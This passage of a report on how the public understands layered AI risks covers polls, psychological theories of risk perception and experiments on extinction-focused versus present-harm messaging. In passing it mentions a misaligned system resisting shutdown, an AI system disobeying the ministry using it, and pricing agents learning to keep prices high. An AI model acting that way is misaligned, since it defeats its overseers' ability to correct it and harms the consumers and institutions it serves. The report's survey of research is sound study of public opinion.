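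People's beliefs about what AI will be able to do affect how they respond to explanations that sort risks by time horizon. If a retired plumber believes that AI will never do a scientist's job, "risks from human-level AI" will sound like fiction to him whatever the date. An Anthropic engineer may expect the same risks in a year or two.

Using AI accounts for some of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among Anthropic staff, the figure was 96%. The staff have a reason to be optimistic, because their employer's value depends on what people expect of AI. But they also build and use the most advanced AI every day, which may help them judge how fast it is improving.

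The public may be catching up. NDTV reports that in a second survey, of 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up 5 points from the first. With samples this large, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and company heads called for a slowdown that same month, but two surveys can't show whether either event caused the rise.

People who expect more from AI don't necessarily fear it more, but in both groups, those who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in each group. The public's lower expectations may therefore be one reason it isn't even more worried about jobs.

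### Concern and salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Pollsters usually measure it with an open question that doesn't mention AI, such as what the country's most important problem is. In the questions about extinction and jobs, the interviewer raises the subject. Someone who has never thought about AI and human survival can therefore say they are "somewhat concerned" about it, even if they worry more about their rent. The 73% of Americans who are concerned could rank AI near the top of their list of problems or near the bottom.

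Anthropic's survey let people select as many harms as they liked from a list of 20 AI harms, with one click each. Yet for 17 of them, a majority said they weren't worried. People also become more selective when they have to choose. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing. When Anthropic asked people for the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, only 27% included slowing it down for safety. The surveys were almost a year apart, so some of the difference may be a real change in opinion.

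Ratings of importance have the same weakness. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers don't show which goal people would give up if they couldn't have both.

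Questions that include a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. These results show strong support for safety, though respondents didn't have to give anything up when they answered.

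Birnbaum describes data centres as one of the most potent AI issues in the midterms, and The Pulse of NH reports that 72% of Americans opposed having a new one in their community. In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. Their complaints resemble those of the village whose wells ran dry, a case that fits awkwardly in the nine-cell table. A politician could win votes by opposing a data centre without mentioning misalignment, so AI's prominence in a campaign doesn't prove that voters rank the risk of extinction highly.

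People can worry about AI without seeing anything they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. He also said that people relate to *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. He said of AI's direction, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

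## Why a layered picture is hard to grasp

To follow a layered picture of AI risk, a person has to keep track of what kind of AI each risk requires, when that AI might arrive, and who acts on whom. Proposed explanations for why this is hard include human psychology, the risks themselves, and the way experts and films present them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose several of the psychological explanations in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they ask why warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement, which is a question about action rather than understanding. They also take their mechanisms from older experiments on other subjects, so applying them to AI is an inference.

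### Psychological distance

According to construal level theory (Trope and Liberman, 2010, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*), people think more abstractly about things that feel remote, whether because they are far away, far in the future, unlikely or happening to other people. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A guest might think about celebrating the couple's love a year ahead, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before. If the theory is right, a war between two countries' AI commanders may stay a vague idea because it seems far off and unlikely.

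The early experiments found large effects. In a 1998 study, people considering the distant future thought more abstractly than people considering the near future, by 0.92 standard deviations. The average person in the distant-future group thought more abstractly than roughly 82% of the near-future group.

Calderon and colleagues repeated this study and one about physical distance, and designed similar tests for social distance and likelihood. In 78 laboratories, 11,775 people chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door could be described as "securing the house" (abstract) or "putting a key in the lock" (concrete).

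| Type of distance | Effect in the original study | Effect in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | No matching study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | No matching study | 0.03 |

With an effect of 0.08, the average member of one group scores higher than only about 53% of the other. The social result was the opposite of the prediction, but it disappeared when the researchers controlled for how positive each answer sounded.

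*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, among other things. It also reports a new experiment in which time did have an effect. The dispute isn't over, but an effect that disappears when people aren't paying close attention is unlikely to explain much about people who glance at headlines.

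People can think about a distant risk in abstract terms without being confused about it. Categories such as "AI-AI risk" are also abstract, so thinking this way might make the risk easier to categorise.

Making a risk feel close can still change people's attitudes. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people worked with an AI system to imagine how a long-term risk would affect them personally. Compared with writing about something unrelated, this made the risk feel closer by 0.80 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Support for related policies rose by 0.67 when the topic was satellite cybersecurity, but by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant, when it was science funding. Similar gains in closeness therefore had very different effects on opinion, and neither experiment was about AI risk.

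### Exponential growth

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each period, but people tend to expect it to grow by the same amount. Psychologists demonstrated this tendency in 1975. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which highly educated people made the same mistake even when they knew about it.

AI chips are a good example. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates how much computing power each quarter's chip sales add. The table starts from a capacity of 1 and compares steady doubling with a straight-line forecast from the first doubling.

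| Months from the start | Doubling every nine months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 27 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 | 16 | 5 |

After nine months the two forecasts are identical, but after three years the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of more than three.

Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why rapid-progress scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument. The bias is well established, but the evidence comes from other subjects, so someone still needs to test whether it affects what laypeople expect of AI.

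It is also hard to say what grows exponentially in AI. Sixteen times as much chip capacity doesn't make AI sixteen times as capable or as dangerous. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extrapolates to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but notes that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. A nurse who wants to know whether AI could do her job would learn little from that number.

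People can also overestimate growth. Epoch AI estimates that new chip capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. Anyone who expected the 2023 rate to continue for three more years would have forecast a 216-fold increase instead of about a 16-fold one.

### Vivid and personal cases

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They also remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people find it hard to think of examples of a superintelligence takeover or to relate one to themselves, because nobody has lived through one, while any parent can imagine losing a child.

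Their evidence about AI comes from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the Center for AI Safety's widely reported 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of teenager Adam Raine.

This could make some parts of a layered picture much more noticeable than others. Harm from an interaction between a person and an AI can have a victim whom the public can identify by name and photograph. But if two petrol stations' AI pricing agents overcharge a town, each driver loses a few euros and probably never finds out.

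The search data show what caught people's attention, but not what they understood. They also depend on the search phrase, because a worried person might type "will AI kill us" instead of "AI extinction". The experiments on personal relevance tested memory, not willingness to engage with an argument.

Nuclear war doesn't fit this explanation neatly. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on the United States, influenced public opinion although no full nuclear war had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions remembered the Second World War. But anyone under 38 in 1983 was born after that war. Pictures and other people's memories must have been enough for many viewers, so people can be moved by a danger they haven't experienced themselves.

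### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers a psychological defence. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing values. People who hear the message may then play it down or reject it.

One part of the theory has held up. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had people in 22 laboratories write about either their own death or dental pain. Afterwards, some completed word fragments such as "coff", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death came up with more death-related words, especially if they did the task straight away.

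The evidence that people then defend their values is much weaker. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tried to reproduce this with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories. The effect did not appear, even in the laboratories that followed detailed advice from the original researchers. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

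Klein and colleagues mention their timing as a possible explanation for the failure. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. The failure still removes much of the support for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that people welcome warnings about AI, because preferring a patriotic essay is very different from ignoring such a warning.

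The little evidence there is about AI suggests that listeners do not react defensively. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard University, after which the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development continued unimpeded, had risen from 50% to 70%. If the listeners had been defensive, their estimates should have fallen or stayed the same.

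These people had chosen to attend, and their median estimate of 50% suggests that many were already worried. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that the attendees resembled AI safety advocates, whom they consider unusually able to engage with messages about death. But the estimates rose most among people who knew least about the subject, which doesn't fit that reply very well.

### A limited capacity for worry

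The Association for Psychological Science credits the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with the term "finite pool of worry", the idea that worrying more about one threat leaves less worry for others. Weber (2006) warned in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* that raising concern about global warming could lower concern about other dangers. If that is right, the nine kinds of AI risk in this picture may be more than anyone can worry about.

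Concern about climate change did fall during the recession that began in 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic was a tougher test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they considered climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell very slightly. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

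Attention to climate change did fall. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, people paid less attention to climate change but worried about it as much as before.

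A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) does support the original idea. It found that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. But people choose what to post, so the surveys that asked people directly are better evidence of how worried they were.

Limited attention could explain why people who say they are concerned about AI rarely name it among the most important problems. It could also mean that someone who spends two minutes on AI news learns about only one of the table's nine cells. Both are inferences from research on other threats. Worry about one AI risk might also spread to the rest, since Sisco and colleagues found that worries about COVID-19 and climate change tended to go together.

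### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of scales. Dread and unfamiliarity stood out in the answers. Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable and could kill many people. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Nuclear accidents scored high on both, which helps explain why laypeople feared nuclear power much more than experts did.

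Human-level AI that nobody can switch off seems to fit both descriptions. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied Slovic's general approach to the German public's views of AI, but didn't measure dread or unfamiliarity. Dread also doesn't easily explain why its respondents rated an AI that knows everything about them as riskier than one that destroys humanity.

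Perceived risks and benefits accounted for 96% of the differences in how good or bad people considered possible developments in AI, while likelihood had no significant effect. This doesn't necessarily mean people ignored probability, because they were asked whether a development would be good or bad, and a house fire is bad however unlikely it is. A chart of AI risks should still show likelihood separately, because people can't judge how likely a development is from how bad they think it would be.

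Slovic and others also found that people who see a technology as useful tend to see it as safe, although many useful things are dangerous. So a student who loves using a chatbot may underrate its dangers even if they understand every category of risk.

### Labels, culprits and stories

Most of the psychological explanations are about worry or action. Even someone calm, attentive and good at mathematics could fail to understand the risks because of problems with the material.

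Experts use "long-term" for both a date and a level of capability. This may mislead laypeople, but that is only an inference. Researchers could easily test it by showing people the term and asking what year they had in mind. Many people may never have come across labels like this one, in which case the labels can't be why they find AI risk confusing.

Overlapping categories cause trouble for specialists. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios, each meant to illustrate one of 12 ways generative AI can fail, and asked eight experts in responsible AI to check them. The researchers then moved two scenarios to different categories and accepted that four others could plausibly belong in more than one.

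In one of these four, a chatbot drafts a letter contesting a parking ticket and cites legal precedents that don't exist. The main failure might be that the model invented the precedents, as models do, or that nobody had told the user what the chatbot couldn't do. Readers who can't decide between these explanations aren't the only ones. However, overlap doesn't always confuse people, who readily call a film both a comedy and a romance.

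Harms without a human culprit may be harder to explain than fraud. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm. Someone looking for a person to blame may struggle to follow a story about two shops' pricing agents, whose owners did nothing obviously wrong. Still, people understand traffic jams, which no driver intends. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, about 30% of people thought several parties should share the job, which is sensible for a problem with many causes.

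Experts also disagree in public, sometimes about whether a risk is real. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A layperson who hears two professors contradict each other may reasonably conclude that nobody knows. Such disagreement affects belief more than understanding, because a person can understand how a misaligned system might resist shutdown without knowing which professor is right. But it does hinder understanding when the professors use the same word to mean different things, as they often do with "catastrophe".

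Films provide a story about AI for people who have no other. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control, but think they also make a serious subject look like a fight between heroes and killer robots. In a British survey that Brauner and colleagues describe, about half of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Picturing an armed robot does little to help people understand gradual risks, such as council staff slowly forgetting how to overrule their software.

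News reports can leave out parts of the picture too. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites research showing that news media around the world concentrated on societal, legal and rights-related risks. But neither films nor the news seems to fully determine what people think. American polls found more concern about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and one would expect the reverse if *The Terminator* were people's main source.

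### Climate change as a comparison

Climate change resembles AI risk in some ways. In both cases, the harm builds up through many people's ordinary choices, much of the worst of it lies in the future, and most of the people contributing to it don't intend it.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the research and found little support for the assumption, often made by campaigners, that people neglect climate change because it feels remote. Polls show that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. People who consider it distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably lead to more action. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, also notes that there is little evidence that reducing distance works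 by itself.

This suggests that making AI risk feel closer may not be enough to make people act. AI risk may still be harder to understand than climate change. Climate scientists can point to one main cause, greenhouse gases, and to a temperature record that anyone can follow. They also overwhelmingly agree that people are causing the warming.

Cloned voices, inflated prices and an AI system that disobeys the ministry using it have different causes, and no single measurement shows whether the overall danger from AI is growing. No single policy would reduce most of the harm across all nine cells, whereas cutting emissions would reduce most of the harm from climate change.

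People have also had much longer to get used to climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. People who had heard about wildfires, floods or melting glaciers were not significantly more or less likely than others to change their view of how serious climate change is. Many people have only recently started using AI, so their opinions about it may be less settled, and a serious accident could change those opinions more than climate research would suggest.

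### What people understand when researchers test them

Very few studies directly test whether laypeople understand AI risk categories. Researchers usually ask how concerned people are instead. For example, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports a survey in which people rated their concern about 12 named kinds of risk, then judged ten applications such as public surveillance and hiring. Someone who worries about "ethical implications" but not about surveillance cameras may not have connected the two. But the ratings wouldn't show whether that person could explain how either one leads to harm.

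Li and colleagues came closest to a real test when they asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Some read only what they were using it for and had to think of what might go wrong, while others also read about a failure.

People were good at spotting failures that a user can see. Of the responses from people who had read only a description of the use, about 27% mentioned invented information and 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory answers. They rarely mentioned how developers collect data or that someone might use the chatbot maliciously. One person called AI "non biased and fact based".

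The participants also worked out harms from the situation, and they named much the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure. In one scenario, Waso says that no African country's name starts with K, though Kenya's does. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. The researchers classed both as failures of common sense, but people foresaw false beliefs in the first case and physical injury in the second.

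The study has several limitations. Because 93% of participants already used generative AI, they may have known more about faulty answers than most Americans do. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which probably made participants less likely to think of malicious use. All 24 scenarios involved a present-day chatbot, so the study couldn't test whether people understand time horizons or harm from interactions among AI systems. No one seems to have asked a representative group of laypeople to sort AI risks by time horizon or by who interacts with whom.

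### Whether the public is the problem

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

There is a good case against blaming the public for this difficulty. Poll respondents can tell misuse from autonomous harm when a question mentions both. Given a concrete situation, Li and colleagues' participants named a much wider range of harms than the researchers had expected from earlier studies. Experts themselves struggle to agree on categories and use the same words for different things, so the public can hardly be faulted for not mastering their taxonomies.

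Some evidence that the public understands AI poorly is also weaker than it looks. Brauner and colleagues found that the public's average ratings of the likelihood of various AI developments covered a narrower range than the experts' did, and concluded that experts have a more nuanced view. But averages can hide strong opinions. If half the public is sure that AI will make people lonely and the other half is sure it won't, the average falls in the middle even though nobody gave a middle rating.

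People don't already know enough, and the defence of the public goes too far if it implies they do. *AI as We Describe It* cites evidence that many people have oversimplified and mistaken ideas about how language models work and handle data, which makes them less aware of the risks. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' participants mostly missed failures that happen before an answer appears on the screen. Clearer labels alone wouldn't fix that, because someone who has never heard that two pricing agents can learn to keep prices high won't find it out from the words "AI-AI risk".

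The categories therefore cause much of the confusion about where a risk belongs, but the public also lacks knowledge about how some harms arise. Researchers could measure both problems by giving laypeople and experts the same unfamiliar cases and asking them who acts on whom, what kind of AI the harm requires and how it would come about. If the experts agreed on the categories and laypeople didn't, better teaching might help. If the experts disagreed too, as Li and colleagues' eight experts did about a parking ticket, someone should fix the categories before teaching them.

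## What experiments show about simplifying the message

A leaflet has no room for nine kinds of AI risk, so its writer has to leave most of them out. Some critics think that putting extinction first does harm, because people thinking about the end of humanity will pay less attention to fraud or biased software. Researchers have tested that claim and have also compared how strongly different messages affect people.

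### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (*Big bang, low bar*). Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call the worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

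One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant the effects would be.

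The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
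| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a margin of error from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a true drop as large as May's is unlikely. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With a 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

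This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. People can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about fraud, just as they went on worrying about climate change during the pandemic. But each participant read five headlines once, which is very different from a year of alarming news. They also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score, whereas someone with $50 to donate has to choose how to divide it.

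The experiments didn't include such choices, which lawmakers and funders have to make all the time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

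*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers political leaders. It finds that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate problems is largely unsupported, because attention to those problems has held steady or grown alongside such talk. That counts against the claim, but attention to present harms might have grown even more without the talk of extinction, and we can't observe what would have happened.

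### Which messages people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

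This method stops people from calling everything important. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. Those weapons also threaten mass death, so the thought of it can't fully explain why extinction messages did badly. People may find a bomb easier to picture than extinction.

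Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can pull down a theme's average. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a message that began "AI was a good therapist". Without it, the theme would have scored around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

A ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 11%. Jobs would rank above extinction, just as it would if the figures were 12% and zero. One theme has to come last even if all six are effective. The test also had no control group that read no message, and people may be wrong about what would make them act.

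The result is compatible with the September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, because a woman could be very concerned about extinction and still pick the jobs message every time. The test also took place before the break-ins of 2026, so a repeat might come out differently. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from late May and early June 2026 in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because voters can be concerned about extinction without ranking AI among their top issues.

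The message test's first two authors, Trippenbach and Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. That gives them a strong reason to find out what works. But they had a theory that extinction messages fail, and their team wrote the messages, so an independent test is valuable.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

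Extinction came last in both countries, which makes the finding more credible. Jobs came first in the American test but far behind the environment in the British one. The American test didn't include an environmental message, and jobs might not have come first if it had. The score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The top score on the index is exactly 100, so the scores were probably scaled to the best-performing message.

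In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to measure real actions as well as intentions. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, although that figure covers all the harms together. The forum post also compares a protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a small-town petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. About 300 people attended the protest and more than 1,800 signed the petition. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest.

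### Making a distant risk feel close

Communicators could also try to make a distant risk feel personal. *The As-If Machine* tried this in 2026 in experiments on science funding (1,007 people) and satellite cybersecurity (894 people). The system asked participants about their lives and wrote the opening of a story about them. In the science experiment, for instance, the story had them wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused.

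One comparison group wrote about something unrelated, and a second read a ready-made story on the same topic. The table shows the advantage of the personalised story over the ready-made one, in standard deviations.

| Topic | How close the risk felt | Support for related policies |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | +0.38 | +0.54 |

Policy support rose much more for satellites than for science funding, as it did in the comparison with unrelated writing. The researchers suspect this was because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. People who knew little about science funding also changed their views more than those who knew a lot about it. But the researchers didn't vary how firm people's opinions were, so something else could explain the difference.

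If they are right, personal stories about AI may change opinions most on subjects people have hardly considered, such as pricing agents that keep prices high. This is a guess, because neither topic studied was an AI risk. The researchers also measured attitudes right after the writing, so the effects may not last.

Anyone writing about AI risk should take some of the participants' complaints seriously. Of the substantive complaints about the satellite story, 37% concerned plausibility, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Of those about the science story, 13% came from people who had focused on their own situation and lost sight of the policy. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups about AI and jobs. People cared a lot about losing work, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the risk to politics. A story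 that makes an accountant afraid for her job might therefore lead her to retrain rather than take political action.

In a study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims increased it more than statistical ones.

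*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) came closer to measuring people's understanding, which is different from their concern. It measured how widely people's answers were spread over 17 types of harm. In the control group, three types accounted for 79% of the answers. The answers were spread as widely as if they had been divided evenly among about 5 types in the control group, 8 for people who read stories, and 13 for people who also discussed them. A story about one patient can therefore help people think of many other harms, especially if they discuss it, although naming a harm is easier than explaining how it happens.

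### What a longer argument can do

Extinction messages do badly when people choose quickly between messages, but they can change beliefs when people spend time on them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 people read packets of articles and answered questions about AI before and after. Most of the packets described AI in either humanlike terms, such as "how they think", or neutral ones, and this difference had little or no immediate effect. But the 97 people who read a packet of warnings about catastrophic and other large-scale harms changed their views substantially.

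So the content of a warning probably matters more than whether it avoids humanlike verbs. But Hou and colleagues paid their participants and excluded anyone who failed a reading test, and few people read a leaflet that carefully.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. It opened with a talk of about 13 minutes by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

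The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys gave the same estimate both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

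The audience chose to attend, and there was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from other influences, such as a wish to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the effect. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper about their own event.

A higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that someone understands the risk better. The Harvard survey didn't test whether anyone could explain the arguments, or whether 70% was a better estimate than 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. But unlike the Harvard audience, they weren't told to assume that companies would face little outside interference, and AI has improved a lot since then.

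### Leading with one familiar harm

A communicator with one minute can lead with a familiar harm, lead with the worst case, or describe several layers of risk. Leading with a familiar harm did better in the message tests, and people can understand such a harm without a theory of superintelligence. If a parent has read about a teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot, a campaigner only has to explain what should change.

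Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by such cases will also reduce catastrophic risks. Safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection could all apply to more dangerous systems. There is some precedent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the death of Molly Russell, a British girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the harm that prompted it.

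But lawmakers could address only the familiar harm. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns might produce only symbolic measures such as age limits for chatbots, which would not prevent a chatbot from helping an adult attack a power grid.

Honesty is also a problem if campaigners talk about children because extinction, which they fear more, doesn't persuade people. The forum post defends alliances with people who oppose data centres for other reasons: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." Choosing a message this way can be honest, since people often support a policy for several reasons and mention the one that matters most to their listener. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about the cost if the patient is short of money.

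Using one harm to promote a policy is misleading when the policy does little about that harm. Suppose a father signs a petition to protect children from companion chatbots, and the campaigners use his signature to promote a law that covers only the largest AI models. The law would not change the cheap app on his daughter's phone. He would have good reason to feel used, even if he later decided that the law was sensible.

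Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning, but people who see only an advertisement won't know it. If they learn of the strategy from an opponent, they may stop trusting warnings about children as well. The campaigners could avoid much of this distrust by asking for a law that really helps children and stating their other reason on the same page. That might make the message slightly less effective, but no one has tested by how much.

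### Leading with the worst case

People whose greatest fear is extinction don't hide their motive when they lead with it. Leading with extinction also explains why they want strong measures before anything terrible has happened. If the only danger were bad advice from chatbots, a government could reasonably wait to see what went wrong and then correct it.

The message can work on a small but powerful audience. The forum post reports that a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, used it to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A parliamentarian can spend half an hour with an expert and ask hard questions, so such a meeting resembles the Harvard event more than a message test.

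The main drawback of a message about extinction is that many members of the public will find the risk less pressing than other problems. Earlier research summarised in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned that other priorities were more important, particularly climate change. More evidence that AI is dangerous might not persuade them, because they think other problems matter more.

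Leading with the worst case can also put too much weight on who gives the warning. Most people can't check a claim about superintelligence, so they have to decide whom to trust. The research company Engagious tested a message that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. A reader who hears only about extinction also doesn't learn what to do when a caller imitates her grandson's voice.

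### Showing the layers

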